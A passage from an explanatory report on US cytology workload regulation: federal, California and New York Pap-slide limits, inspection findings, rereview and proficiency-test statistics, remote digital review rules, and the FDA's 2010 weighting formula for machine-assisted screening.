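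In Bredt's example, a cytotechnologist who has trouble screening at a high rate might get a limit of 80 slides a day. He stressed that the lower limit then binds the laboratory "just as though that limit were the maximum". If she screens for six hours, her maximum is 6 × 80 ÷ 8, or 60 slides. A laboratory that used the legal figure of 100 in the formula would get 75, and might think she was within her limit of 80. But at 75 slides she would be screening 12.5 an hour, when her supervisor had judged that she should do no more than ten.

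In practice, individual limits below the legal maximum are rare. Bredt, an inspector, estimated in 2010 that laboratories set 95 to 99 percent of cytotechnologists at the maximum. This was his impression, not a survey, but he had examined these records for years.

The estimate could be harmless if nearly everyone can read accurately at 12.5 slides an hour. Nearly everyone should then have the maximum, and differences between people would show up only above 100 slides, which is the most a supervisor can legally allow. Bredt said some pathologists and medical directors held a similar view. They considered 100 arbitrary and thought some cytotechnologists might even do better at higher limits, because they get into a rhythm. He had also met laboratory directors who thought 100 was too many for anybody.

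A less flattering explanation is that supervisors leave the limit at 100 because lowering it creates problems for the laboratory. If a laboratory lowers someone's limit to 80, it has another rule it could break, which requires separate calculations and records, and it loses some of that person's output. Leaving the limit at 100 avoids these problems, and someone who screens for 6.5 hours will stay well below 100 slides anyway.

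A supervisor also has little evidence to work with. Suppose a cytotechnologist reads 8,000 Pap slides in six months and 5 percent of them, or 400, are abnormal. If she misses 20 percent of these, she reports 80 abnormal slides as normal, and a 10 percent review of the slides she reported as normal will include about eight of them. If she misses 10 percent, it will include about four. That difference could be due to chance, so even a conscientious supervisor could struggle to tell a good screener from a mediocre one in a single review period.

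The review also would not show how many slides she should read. It measures her errors at her present workload, and the regulation has no formula for converting an error rate into a number of slides. To find out whether she would miss fewer abnormalities at 80 slides than at 100, the supervisor would have to compare her results at both workloads. This helps explain why most supervisors end up using the one number the law provides.

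Individual limits are weakest for a pathologist who works alone, because the same person sets the limit, works under it and is the only judge of the work. Moriarty pointed out that such a pathologist does not have to do the 10 percent review, since it would only mean looking at the same cases again.

### Stricter limits in California and New York

States may set tighter limits than the federal one. *Section 1271* of the California Business and Professions Code (2021) limits a cytotechnologist to 80 gynecologic slides read by hand in 24 hours. Like the federal limit, this one applies to the total across all employers. It falls in proportion for anyone who also reads other kinds of slide or has other duties, such as staining.

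California law does more than federal law to reveal second jobs. Each cytotechnologist must record her hours and the name and address of every laboratory she reads slides for, so an inspector knows which other laboratories to check. Laboratories must also calculate each week the share of slides that each cytotechnologist finds abnormal. A sudden fall in that share could mean that someone is reading too fast. If a union represents the cytotechnologists, its contract with the employer must include the workload limits, so the staff can enforce them without waiting for an inspection.

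The California section does not set a minimum number of hours for the 80 slides, so the federal pace of 12.5 slides an hour applies, and 80 slides take at least 6.4 hours. A cytotechnologist with no other duties who screens for 6.5 hours could read 80 slides under California law and 81 under federal law. The state limit makes a large difference only to people who screen for longer than 6.5 hours.

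New York's limit is also 80 gynecologic slides, but screening that many must take at least an eight-hour workday. This is the current standard in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), which also sets out a revision the state proposed in August 2026. Under the current standard, laboratories prorate the limit for shorter periods, so the maximum in four hours is 40. A screener who also reads other kinds of slide may screen up to 100 in total, including no more than 80 gynecologic slides. New York excludes breaks and other duties from screening time, whereas the federal clause mentions other duties but not breaks.

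A laboratory director in New York can raise the limit for a particular person to as many as 96 gynecologic slides a day. The person must read only gynecologic slides, and the director has to consider that person's experience, documented accuracy and proficiency test results. The director must also send the state a form for each person whose limit goes up.

A federal supervisor can start everyone at a limit of 100 and needs a reason to set a lower one. In New York, the director starts people at 80 and needs evidence to raise the limit. If Bredt's estimate is roughly right, most people stay at their starting limit, so where it is set matters a great deal. New York also requires some check on slides called normal by a pathologist who screens alone, such as exchanging them with another pathologist.

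The August 2026 revision would raise New York's limit to the federal limit of 100 slides and delete the 96-slide exception, which would no longer be needed. The wording would also change from an eight-hour workday to eight hours spent examining slides, so someone who took an hour of breaks would need nine hours at work to reach 100 slides. Reassessment every six months would remain.

| Rule | Pap slides read by hand in 24 hours | Average time per slide at the maximum, over eight hours |
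|---|---|---|
| Federal | 100 | 4.8 minutes |
| California | 80 | 6 minutes |
| New York, current | 80 | 6 minutes |
| New York, current, with the director's approval | up to 96 | 5 minutes |
| New York, proposed in August 2026 | 100 | 4.8 minutes |

The recommendation that Bengtsson and Malm cite also sets a pace of six minutes a slide, and New York would be moving away from that pace. Moriarty believed that American laboratories push harder for productivity than European ones, which often face less pressure over workload.

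New York does not appear to have published a decision on the proposal. The Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards* web page, where the state posts these documents, gave September 4, 2026 as the comment deadline and listed the February 2026 pathology standards as current. On September 2 the state amended its broader laboratory regulations, partly to match federal rules on who may direct a laboratory, but the Wadsworth Center's announcement of the amendments does not mention slide limits.

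According to the New York State Department of Health's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Pathology Standards* (2026), the state circulated the previous revision in November 2024, received three comments and made it effective 15 months later, in February 2026. At the same pace, New York screeners would keep the limit of 80 until about November 2027.

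## How inspectors check the count and laboratories check accuracy

Laboratories count slides and hours every day, and inspectors look at the records about every two years. An inspector can tell from the records that someone read too many slides, but not how many abnormal slides that person missed. Someone has to reread the slides or test the screener on slides with known diagnoses to find that out.

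### Inspecting the records

Inspectors must check at least every two years that a US cytology laboratory meets the CLIA rules. State agencies carry out these inspections for CMS, but a laboratory can choose an approved accrediting body instead, such as the College of American Pathologists. In 1997 the CDC counted 3,700 cytology laboratories, 74 percent of them accredited. Federal inspectors also visited about 5 percent of the accredited laboratories each year.

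These federal visits give accreditors a reason to be strict. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College, told Paxton that the worst thing an accreditor could do was be lenient about workload and have a federal inspector find the problem later. He also said that inspectors in both systems vary in which rules they emphasize, so whether anyone notices a breach depends partly on who visits.

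To check the limit, an inspector needs each person's limit, their daily tally of slides and hours, and the laboratory's written policy. The inspector prorates the limit for the hours worked and compares the result with the number of slides. Bredt did this with a calculator. He said, "I've never, ever seen a lab that has caught someone screening too many slides." He also said that the breaches he found came as a complete surprise to the laboratory.

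He suspected the forms were at fault. Staff could see at a glance that a total was below 100, but they had to calculate to account for the hours. His remark covers one inspector's experience up to 2010, and a laboratory that had corrected a breach might not have told him. But a more recent inspection in Texas closely fits his account.

Inspectors list violations in a statement of deficiencies, which quotes each rule and gives the evidence that the laboratory broke it. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) for Pathology Reference Laboratory in San Antonio includes one cytotechnologist's daily tally for February and March of that year. The cytotechnologist exceeded their individual limit, which was well below the federal one, on 32 of 47 days. The table shows four of those days. The federal limits in the last column come from the prorating formula, rounded down to whole slides.

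| Day in 2024 | Hours screening | Slides read | Individual limit | Federal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 8.0 | 100 | 64 | 100 |
| February 13 | 1.98 | 26 | 15 | 24 |
| March 13 | 5.0 | 45 | 40 | 62 |
| March 20 | 4.75 | 83 | 38 | 59 |

The cytotechnologist never read more than 100 slides in a day, so a manager who looked only at the totals would have seen nothing wrong. Even adjusted for hours worked, only four of the 32 days exceeded the federal limit. The other 28 exceeded only a lower limit that the laboratory had set for this person and then failed to apply. Bredt estimates that very few laboratories set lower limits for individuals.

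The laboratory's written policy may explain part of the failure. It allowed an average of 12.5 slides an hour, the federal rate, and a manager who applied that rate to everyone would have found no violation on those 28 days. The policy does not explain March 20, when the cytotechnologist averaged less than three and a half minutes a slide, which is faster than the policy allowed.

The inspectors' arithmetic also contained a mistake. They gave the individual limit as 7.5 slides an hour, but their daily limits work out to eight. At 7.5, the limit for an eight-hour day would have been 60 slides instead of 64, so the mistake favored the laboratory.

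A bigger weakness of this method is that the inspector has to trust the hours in the tally. On three days the San Antonio cytotechnologist recorded 100 slides in 8.0 hours, the federal maximum. Those hours may be accurate, but if the person had screened for only seven hours on one of those days, the limit would have been 87 slides, and an inspector with only the tally could not have detected the excess.

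Some laboratories keep no tally. Two pathologists in San Antonio had begun screening non-gynecologic slides about two months before the inspection and had no individual limits and no record of their slides or hours. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) for Keystone Urology Specialists in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, reports that the two pathologists who screened slides there had no individual limits or workload records for 2022, 2023 or the first months of 2024.

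Judging by its report numbers, the Lancaster laboratory handled about 20 cytology cases in one week of August 2023, so nobody there was likely to come near 100 slides in a day. The survey team reread 520 slides that the laboratory had reported as negative and disagreed with three results. All three were urine samples with too few cells, or too much blood and debris, to support any diagnosis. The laboratory should have reported them as unsatisfactory, and its supervising pathologist agreed.

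Lancaster therefore kept bad records but produced mostly sound results, although a few urine samples a day put little strain on anyone. Bredt usually found breaches in two types of laboratory. One type, which includes Lancaster, had a low volume and no proper system for recording workload. The other demanded very high productivity from its cytotechnologists. A missing tally is a violation in both, but it is much more dangerous in the second, because the tally is the main evidence of how fast people are working.

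### Penalties and closures

When a cytotechnologist exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide that person read that day. Bredt said this was clear from the CMS inspections he had seen, and that the laboratory must submit evidence of the rescreening before it can pass.

This could be expensive. On the 32 days listed in San Antonio, the cytotechnologist read about 1,870 slides, according to the tally. Rereading all of them at the fastest legal pace would take about 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. A laboratory that expected to bear this expense would gain little by letting people work too fast. But it would bear the expense only for breaches that somebody found, and the inspectors reviewed only two months of this person's tally.

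CMS can also impose formal sanctions, after giving the laboratory a chance to correct its problems. According to the CDC, CMS chooses among them based on how serious the deficiencies are and how much they threaten patients. It can impose a plan of correction, monitor the laboratory on site, fine it or suspend its Medicare payments for certain tests. In more serious cases, it can limit, suspend or revoke the laboratory's certificate, or go to court. A laboratory can appeal.

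Between 1992 and 1994 the agency, then called HCFA, closed ten cytology laboratories, less than 1 percent of those certified, because it considered them a threat to public health. The CDC mentions deficiencies that included a high proportion of false negatives, but it does not attribute any of the closures to the slide limit.

Evidence about accuracy came from specialized surveys, in which an outside contractor reread a laboratory's slides. The government carried out 263 of these surveys in fiscal years 1989 to 1996 and found serious deficiencies in 108 laboratories, or 41 percent. It barred 20 from Medicare, and from 1993 on it limited, suspended or revoked the certificates of 12. The government chose some of the laboratories after complaints or earlier findings, so the 41 percent figure does not represent laboratories in general.

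The contractor reread at least 0.1 percent of a laboratory's annual volume, with a minimum of 100 specimens. That is a small sample for finding rare errors. If 1 percent of a laboratory's normal results were wrong, 100 of them chosen at random would have a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. The agency could order more rereading if the first results looked bad, but a laboratory with a moderately high error rate could easily pass the first round.

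A much larger review took place in Rhode Island after a specialized survey in 1993 found substantial deficiencies at a hospital laboratory. The hospital temporarily closed the laboratory and had almost 30,000 Pap slides reread. The original result was correct in 99.4 percent of cases. The CDC used the review as an example of why rereading all of a laboratory's slides is rarely productive.

A laboratory can have a figure like this and still have a high false-negative rate, because few slides are abnormal. In the CDC's example, a laboratory with a false-negative rate of 20 percent made five errors in 1,000 slides, so 99.5 percent of its results were correct. The Rhode Island laboratory was wrong on about 180 slides. If most of those were missed abnormalities, and abnormal slides were as scarce as in the CDC's example, its false-negative rate was above the level at which the CDC recommends an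 investigation.

The CDC's working group preferred a new Pap test to a second look at the old slide for women whose slides a closed laboratory had read. A new test can find lesions that the laboratory missed and lesions that have developed since. But health officials cannot reach every woman, and some of those they reach will not come back for one.

### Certified premises and remote review

The 1988 statute requires all cytology screening to take place on the premises of a certified laboratory. This supports the slide limit, because a laboratory has little way of checking how long someone spends on slides at home. It also means that inspectors know where to find the slides, the records and the people who do the screening.

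During the COVID-19 emergency, CMS stopped enforcing the rule so that staff could work from home. It resumed enforcement for glass slides after the emergency ended in May 2023, but continued to allow remote review of digital slides, which are scanned images that a pathologist views on a screen. On September 23, 2025, it withdrew that permission for cytology in a revised memo to state inspection agencies, *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Post-Public Health Emergency (PHE) Guidance* (2025).

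The change took effect six months later, on March 23, 2026. Since then, anyone who reviews digital cytology slides outside the main laboratory has needed a separate CLIA certificate for each location, as the College of American Pathologists confirms in *CMS action on remote sign-out raises questions. Here are the answers* (2025). A pathologist's home office would count as a separate location.

CMS ended remote reading of digital cytology slides for a legal reason. Its staff told the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP) that the agency had no statutory authority to make the pandemic exception permanent, according to ASCP's *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images* (2025). CMS did not claim that remote reading of these slides was less accurate. In the same memo, it allowed remote review to continue for other digital pathology, on the grounds that a secure connection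 is an extension of the laboratory and requires no microscope.

Eight organizations objected that November in a joint letter, *Continuation of Remote Digital Cytology Review under CLIA Enforcement Discretion* (Association for Pathology Informatics, 2025). They argued that the specimen never leaves the certified laboratory and that "only pixels are transmitted". They also warned that the change would harm rural areas that depend on remote readers, when they expected a national shortage of pathologists and cytotechnologists. They thought the safeguards already used for other digital pathology, such as secure access and lists of remote staff, would be enough.

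Their comparison with other digital pathology is persuasive on accuracy, since CMS accepted the same arrangement there. Digital review might even make the slide limit easier to enforce, because a viewing system could record when a screener opened and closed each slide, and an inspector could check those times against the hours in the tally. But they did not explain in their letter how CMS could ignore a rule that Congress had written specifically for cytology.

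The American Society for Clinical Pathology tried to answer that point at a meeting with CMS on February 13 and in a formal letter six days later (ASCP, 2026). The society accepted that the statute prevents cytotechnologists from screening remotely, but argued that it covers only screening, not a pathologist's final interpretation of a slide.

The statute supports this distinction because it refers to "all cytological screening". The federal regulation more broadly requires laboratories to evaluate cytology slides on certified premises. If the society is right about the statute, CMS could change the regulation without new legislation. Pathologists could then interpret digital slides from home, while cytotechnologists, who do most of the work that the slide limit covers, would still have to work on site.

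The restriction was still in place in the summer of 2026. CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows* (2026) reports that a group of pathology directors criticized it in *Nature Medicine* in May for restricting methods that laboratories already used widely. New York adopted the same policy from the same date, according to the New York State Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2025).

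Pathologists sometimes look at cells during a biopsy to tell the doctor whether the needle has collected enough. CAP (2026) reported on March 31 that CMS had clarified that a pathologist who does this from another site needs a separate certificate there, but that the check does not count as a separate examination toward the workload limit.

The rule could still change. CMS singled out digital pathology and AI in its July 2026 request for comments on the CLIA regulations, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's blog post *Tying Together* (2026). The post also lists H.R. 8890, a House bill on CLIA and digital pathology. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) sent its comments in mid-September. If CMS is right that the statute leaves it no choice, only new legislation can restore remote screening.

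### Rereading slides called normal

A laboratory that stays within the slide limit still needs to know whether its screeners are accurate. It checks this mainly by reviewing 10 percent of the cases they called normal.

To see how much the review can achieve, suppose a cytotechnologist reads 100 slides a day for 125 days, about six months of work, and 5 percent of the slides are abnormal. The laboratory rereads a random 10 percent of the slides she called normal, and the second reader recognizes 80 percent of the abnormal slides among them. For simplicity, neither reader calls a normal slide abnormal. The table compares a cytotechnologist who finds 80 percent of abnormal slides with one who finds 90 percent.

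| Over six months | 80 percent sensitivity | 90 percent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Slides read | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Abnormal slides among them | 625 | 625 |
| Abnormal slides missed | 125 | about 63 |
| Missed slides in the 10 percent sample | about 12 | about 6 |
| Missed slides the second reader finds | about 10 | about 5 |

The supervisor sees a difference of only about five detected misses, which could be chance. Suppose the supervisor investigates anyone with eight or more in six months. If the misses turn up at random, the weaker cytotechnologist will escape investigation about 22 percent of the time, and the better one will be investigated about 13 percent of the time.

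With two years of data, the expected totals would be 40 and 20, and a cutoff between them would misjudge each cytotechnologist only about 3 percent of the time. By then, however, the weaker one would have missed 500 abnormal slides. The reassessment of individual limits every six months comes too soon for this evidence to be reliable. The example also assumes the legal maximum of 100 slides every day. Most people read fewer, so a real supervisor would have even less data.

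The review does little to protect patients directly. It catches ten of the weaker cytotechnologist's 125 misses, and the other 115 are reported as normal. In effect, it raises the sensitivity of her screening from 80 percent to 81.6 percent. The second reader needs at least 96 hours to examine the roughly 1,200 slides in the review. Rereading all the normal slides would catch about 100 of the 125 misses but would take about 960 hours, almost as long as the original screening.

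The second reader's errors also make the cytotechnologist look more accurate than she is. In the example, the weaker cytotechnologist finds 500 abnormal slides, and the second reader detects ten of her misses in a 10 percent sample, which implies 100 misses overall. That gives a false-negative rate of 100 ÷ (100 + 500), or 16.7 percent, when her true rate is 20 percent.

The example's assumptions are reasonably realistic. Its second readers find a definite precancerous lesion or cancer in about 0.8 percent of slides called normal, and the CDC says the rate is generally less than 1 percent. A laboratory can collect more evidence by also counting slides with merely doubtful cells. The CDC allows this for internal reviews but not for reviews by regulators.

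Only a random sample yields a false-negative rate, but it is an inefficient way to find errors. The five-year look-back targets slides where errors are more likely. When a patient is newly diagnosed with a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must review all the normal Pap slides it still has from her previous five years. If it finds a significant error that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue a corrected report.

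Since the disease usually takes years to develop, some of these women will have had abnormal cells on an earlier slide. A supervisor can also see whether the errors come from one screener or involve one kind of cell. But the reviewer knows the patient became ill and may search much harder than anyone would in routine work. The correction also comes late, because the patient already has the lesion that an earlier result might have helped her avoid.

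Longer gaps between tests have made the look-back less informative. When women had a Pap test every year, the laboratory might have four or five earlier slides to review. A woman tested every three years usually has one slide in the five-year window, or none if she used another laboratory.

The look-back also depends on laboratories doing it. The San Antonio inspectors found no written procedure for locating and reviewing the earlier slides. They also examined five cases from a log in which the laboratory compared Pap results with tissue samples. In one, the Pap slide showed a more serious lesion than the laboratory had reported, and the laboratory's supervising pathologist agreed. One error in five such cases can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, but the laboratory should have identified it in its own comparison.

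### Proficiency tests and the dispute over speed

Rereading checks screeners' work on whatever slides came in. A proficiency test uses slides with known answers, so a few hours of testing can include as many abnormal slides as a screener would see in a day or more of ordinary work. Congress required such tests in 1988 and said they should take place "to the extent practicable, under normal working conditions".

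The test in the 1992 regulations gave each person two hours to read ten slides, or five an hour. Employers could legally require up to 12.5 an hour at work, so a cytotechnologist could pass the test at less than half the speed her job might demand. Between 30 and 60 percent of the test slides had to be abnormal, compared with about 5 percent on an average day, and the pass mark was 90 percent.

Two advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen, sued the health department (HHS) in January 1993. They argued that five slides an hour was not a normal working condition. The trial court agreed in August 1995 and ordered the department to propose a new rule within 90 days.

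The department complied while it appealed, and HCFA and CDC's *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing* (1995) proposed cutting the time for ten slides from two hours to 45 minutes. The agencies made clear that they preferred the old rule, and they asked for comments on alternatives, such as testing each person at their actual working speed, or keeping the two hours and raising the number of slides to 25. They doubted that anyone could collect enough suitable slides for a 25-slide test.

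In May 1996 Judge Wald wrote for the appeals court that the statute did not require the test to copy the workplace exactly, so a slower test might be lawful. But she found the department's explanation for its choice, which relied mainly on a similar test in Maryland, "simply too terse". She asked what the average working pace was, and why the department could not test people at that pace.

During the lawsuit, the department had offered a better argument, that abnormal slides take longer to read and the test contains many more of them. The court refused to consider it because the department had not given it when making the rule. The court left the testing rule in force and told the department either to explain the rule properly or to finish writing a new one.

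The department replied almost four years later, in HCFA and CDC's *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2000). It withdrew the 45-minute proposal and kept the original two hours, mainly for the reason the court had refused to hear. It added that 100 slides a day was a maximum and that many people work more slowly. It also said that test slides might have unfamiliar staining, the answer forms would be new, and people would be nervous.

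The argument about abnormal slides is sound in principle, but how much extra time it justifies depends on how long abnormal slides take. Suppose a cytotechnologist reads 95 normal slides and five abnormal ones in eight hours. If a normal slide takes four minutes, each abnormal slide takes 20, and a test with six normal and four abnormal slides would take 104 minutes, so two hours would be about right. If a normal slide takes four and a half minutes, each abnormal one takes 10.5, and the same test would take only 69 minutes. The department gave no measured times, and it never answered the judge's question about the average pace.

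Even a test at full speed would have differed from ordinary work in a more important way, because someone who knows that about half the slides are abnormal will search each one carefully. In routine screening, a cytotechnologist may read 20 or more slides before reaching an abnormal one, and she can miss it because she has stopped expecting to find anything. A test with the usual 5 percent of abnormal slides would need 100 slides, a full day's work, to include just five abnormal ones.

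One solution would be to mix test slides into the normal workload without telling the screener. The agencies rejected this in 1995 because they thought that staff would recognize the slides immediately and that nobody could stop them from consulting one another. That objection was reasonable for glass slides from an outside supplier but would be weaker for digital images. The agencies were already considering computer-based tests, but they noted that existing ones could measure only how well a screener interprets suspicious cells, not how well the screener locates them, which is where a rushed screener is likely to fail first.

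For years, most cytotechnologists faced no federal test. No organization applied to run one after the 1992 rules, and nobody responded when the CDC sought a contractor in 1993 to obtain slides for the test. Wisconsin applied but withdrew because it could not find enough slides. In 1995, only Maryland had an approved program, with 80 laboratories. National testing began in 2005, 17 years after the statute, according to *Cytology PT* (Moriarty, Fatheree and Laucirica, 2009).

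Part of the difficulty is that three pathologists must agree unanimously on the diagnosis for each slide, and a biopsy must confirm any precancerous lesion or cancer. These requirements make the answers trustworthy but favor clear examples. Ann Moriarty told Paxton that the test uses the best slides and does not identify people who cannot do their daily work. She thought workload limits had done much more to improve cytology than the tests had, and that the tests mainly made people better at taking them.

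Ten slides are also too few to separate good readers from poor ones. If all slides were equally difficult and counted equally, a reader who averages 80 percent correct would pass about 38 percent of the time, and one who averages 90 percent would fail about 26 percent of the time. In 2006 a federal advisory committee recommended testing with 20 slides or images every three years. With 20 slides and the same pass mark, the weaker reader would pass only about 21 percent of the time, but the better reader's failure rate would rise to about 32 percent.

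The College of American Pathologists began offering the test in 2006, but wanted Congress to replace it with compulsory education that used more realistic cases. In 2005 the House of Representatives passed a bill to suspend testing, and in 2008 it passed another to replace it, but the Senate passed neither. Michael Henry, a cytology director at the Mayo Clinic, saw some value in the first round of tests, because a few people who probably should not have been screening failed and were removed. He was less sure that later rounds had improved anything.

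The test is still mandatory, and the 2025 CMS memo requires staff to take it on glass slides at the laboratory's main site, with a proctor present.

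## How the count changed when machines chose what the screener sees

The limit of 100 slides is based on a person searching the whole of each slide. Since 2003, laboratories have been able to use machines that search the slide first and show the cytotechnologist only a few areas. Reading a slide this way takes less time, so regulators had to decide how much it should count toward the limit. They began by giving each machine its own, higher maximum. These separate maximums worked badly, and in 2010 the FDA replaced them with a formula that weights each slide by how much of it a person examines.

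### Two machines with separate limits

In July 1999, when such machines were still in development, an advisory workgroup of pathologists and cytotechnologists suggested that no single limit would suit every machine, according to CDC's *Image-Assisted Cytology Workload Assessment and Measure* (2013), the agency's plan for a survey of laboratories. In 2003 the government amended the CLIA regulations to require each manufacturer to state a maximum workload in its machine's instructions, which laboratories must follow. This let the limit change with the technology, but it also gave influence over the limit to companies that sell their machines partly on speed. The FDA's review of their evidence became the main check on their commercial interest.

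The FDA approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003 and Becton Dickinson's FocalPoint GS in 2008. Both scan a stained slide and select the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells, 22 for ThinPrep and ten for FocalPoint. The cytotechnologist then looks at each field through a microscope.

If every field the machine selected looks normal, the screener can report the slide as normal without looking at the rest of it. This is a field-of-view review. She must do a full manual review, searching the whole slide herself, if any field looks abnormal or suggests that the sample is inadequate, or if the machine fails to select any fields.

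The original instructions allowed 200 slides in a day of at least eight hours on the ThinPrep system and 170 on FocalPoint. The physician James Linder, writing while the limit of 200 was in force, thought many or most users had doubled their output. Ann Moriarty told Paxton that most studies showed a smaller increase, of 30 to 50 percent. The pathologist Tarik Elsheikh thought the machines' effect on productivity was more striking than their improvement in detection.

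In *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, an FDA presentation to a federal advisory committee, Faison (2012) explained how the manufacturers' trials produced the two limits. Each trial compared machine-assisted screening with manual screening at four US laboratories. The trials aimed to show equal accuracy, since the expected benefit was speed. Cytotechnologists using the machine could look outside the fields it selected only if they found something abnormal inside them, because even a quick look elsewhere would have made the machine seem more accurate than it was.

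The laboratories recorded how many slides each person read each day and for how many hours. The analysts discarded days of less than four hours and any data from a cytotechnologist whose accuracy had fallen. They calculated hourly rates from the rest, took a rate between the 85th and 90th percentiles, and multiplied it by eight to get a daily limit. A limit of 200 slides corresponds to 25 an hour, or 2.4 minutes each, and a limit of 170 to about 21 an hour, or 2.8 minutes each.

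This method biases the limit upward. People worked faster than the chosen rate on only 10 to 15 percent of the days, and the calculation allowed no time for breaks. The analysts left out anyone whose accuracy fell, so they based a limit for everybody on people who stayed accurate when working quickly. They also assumed that people don't slow down or tire, so someone who read 100 slides in a four-hour session would support a limit of 200 in eight hours.

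Faison considered the method acceptable for setting an upper limit but not for setting everyday productivity. That distinction would be reasonable if supervisors regularly set lower limits for individuals, but Bredt estimates that they rarely do.

### Why one number per machine failed

Under the original instructions, a slide counted once whether the cytotechnologist looked only at the selected fields or went on to search the whole slide. A full search takes much longer, so a limit of 200 slides could be right only for a particular mix of the two. In the ThinPrep trial, an average of 22 percent of slides needed full manual review. In the FocalPoint trial the figure was 31 percent, partly because the organizers had added abnormal slides. At least 14.8 percent of its slides were abnormal to some degree, compared with 7.3 percent in the ThinPrep trial.

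A laboratory whose slides needed full review more often than this could overload its staff without exceeding the stated limit. Faison gave the example of 200 slides, half of which need full review. The 100 full reviews alone would reach the federal maximum for manual screening, and the cytotechnologist would still have 100 other slides to check. By the FDA's later estimates of reading times, the whole batch would take 12.5 hours.

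The share of slides that need full review depends on the patients, because a clinic that treats women with earlier abnormal results will send more abnormal slides. It also depends on the cytotechnologist, who may search any slide in full if she is uneasy about it. The single limit therefore allowed the most work in laboratories with difficult slides and careful staff, because each slide took longer there.

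Inspectors also disagreed about the count. Paxton reports that the manufacturers' instructions had only a line or two on workload and did not explain how to count a slide that a person had examined both with machine assistance and manually. CMS inspectors counted such slides one way, while inspectors from the College of American Pathologists accepted 200 machine-assisted slides as long as the laboratory recorded them separately from its manual work.

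In August 2009, CMS asked the FDA to settle the matter. According to Gagnon's 2012 CDC presentation, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, CMS inspectors had found counting errors and had also found that both machines had trouble identifying unsatisfactory slides and certain types of abnormal cells.

When the first machine came out, Moriarty also heard rumors of owners telling cytotechnologists they could not go home until they finished 200 slides. She did not know of anyone who worked this way. But such an owner could have stayed within the limit, because staff could take longer than eight hours and every slide would have gone through the machine.

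### The FDA's formula

The FDA first estimated how long each kind of review takes. For a full manual review it used 4.8 minutes, the average at the federal maximum. In an eight-hour day (480 minutes) of 200 ThinPrep slides with 22 percent full review, the cytotechnologist looks at the selected fields on all 200 slides and searches 44 of them in full. If a field-of-view review takes *f* minutes, then:

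200*f* + (44 × 4.8) = 480

This gives about 1.34 minutes for *f*, and the FDA used 1.35. A slide that gets both reviews takes 1.35 + 4.8, or 6.15 minutes. If X is the number of slides that get both reviews and Y is the number that get only a field-of-view review, an eight-hour day is full when:

6.15X + 1.35Y = 480

Dividing by 4.8 converts the minutes into slides:

1.28X + 0.28Y = 100

Faison gave the example of a day with 60 slides that need both reviews. These use 1.28 × 60, or 76.8, of the 100 available. The remaining 23.2 is enough for 82 slides at 0.28 each, so the cytotechnologist can read 142 slides in total, well short of 200.

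The same formula again gives a time of about 1.34 minutes for the selected fields when applied to the FocalPoint trial, with 170 slides and 31 percent full review. Faison thought this agreement between two independent trials made the calculation more credible.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations take the 4.8 minutes from the legal limit. The FDA's Gutierrez (2016) later told the same advisory committee, in *Cytology Workload Issues*, that the trials did not time individual slides. It is also odd that ten fields take as long to review as 22, unless much of the time goes to tasks that do not depend on the number of fields.

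The FDA decided that weights of 1.28 and 0.28 would be too awkward for laboratories to use every day. It adopted what Faison called a "simpler and safer" version:

1.5X + 0.5Y = 100

A field-of-view review counts as half a slide, a full manual review still counts as one, and a slide that gets both counts as one and a half. The total may not exceed 100 slide equivalents. The FDA announced these weights in a safety notice to laboratories on July 27, 2010, and they apply to both machines.

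The rounding adds 0.22 of a slide, or about one minute, to every slide that goes through the machine. If a share *p* of the slides needs full review, the new daily maximum is 100 ÷ (0.5 + *p*). At the ThinPrep trial's 22 percent, the maximum is 100 ÷ 0.72, or about 139 slides, instead of 200. At FocalPoint's 31 percent, it is 100 ÷ 0.81, or about 123, instead of 170.

| Share of slides needing full review | Maximum with weights of 1.28 and 0.28 | Maximum with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 |
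|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 200 |
| 10 percent | 263 | 167 |
| 22 percent (ThinPrep trial) | 200 | 139 |
| 31 percent (FocalPoint trial) | 169 | 123 |
| 50 percent | 128 | 100 |
| All | 78 | 67 |

Under the 2010 weights, a cytotechnologist may read 200 slides only if none of them needs full review. If half of them need it, the maximum is 100, the same as for reading by hand. If more than half need it, she may read fewer slides with the machine than by hand.

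By the FDA's time estimates, screening 139 slides at the ThinPrep trial's mix would take about 5.6 hours, so the simpler formula leaves more than two hours to spare in an eight-hour day. Some of that margin is needed because the estimates came from unusually fast days and allowed no breaks.

In one of the worked examples in the FDA's notice, a cytotechnologist examines 15 non-gynecologic smears, ten small non-gynecologic preparations, 50 Pap slides by selected fields only, 20 Pap slides both by selected fields and in full, and five slides for quality control. These 100 slides count as 15 + 5 + 25 + 30 + 5, or 80. The agency also complained that supervisors were not setting individual limits as the law required. It made both manufacturers revise their instructions and notify their customers.

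Bredt told Paxton that some people in the field objected to counting a slide as one and a half because they thought a cytotechnologist should not be penalized for finding something abnormal. They argued that she already has an impression of the slide from the selected fields, so the full search should take less time than on an unfamiliar slide. Bredt saw some merit in this.

The weighting also creates a practical difficulty, because a cytotechnologist doesn't know how much a slide will count until she has looked at the fields. At 99.5 slide equivalents, she can open one more slide and finish at 100 if the fields look normal. If they don't, she has to search the whole slide and finishes at 101. To avoid exceeding the limit, she has to stop early or pass the full review to a colleague who still has room. A screener near her limit also has a reason to dismiss a doubtful cell, since following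 it up uses as much of her allowance as two normal slides.

### Measured reading times

The FDA had calculated its weights without measuring how long anyone took to screen a slide. In 2013 the CDC wrote that no data supported a standard way of counting, and it planned a timing study. By then, professional societies were advising laboratories to stay well below the legal maximum.

Renshaw, Underwood and colleagues timed 11 cytotechnologists as they read 550 consecutive slides on the ThinPrep system (*Time consumed by microscopic and nonmicroscopic tasks in image-assisted gynecologic screening*, 2016). The table compares their averages with the FDA's figures.

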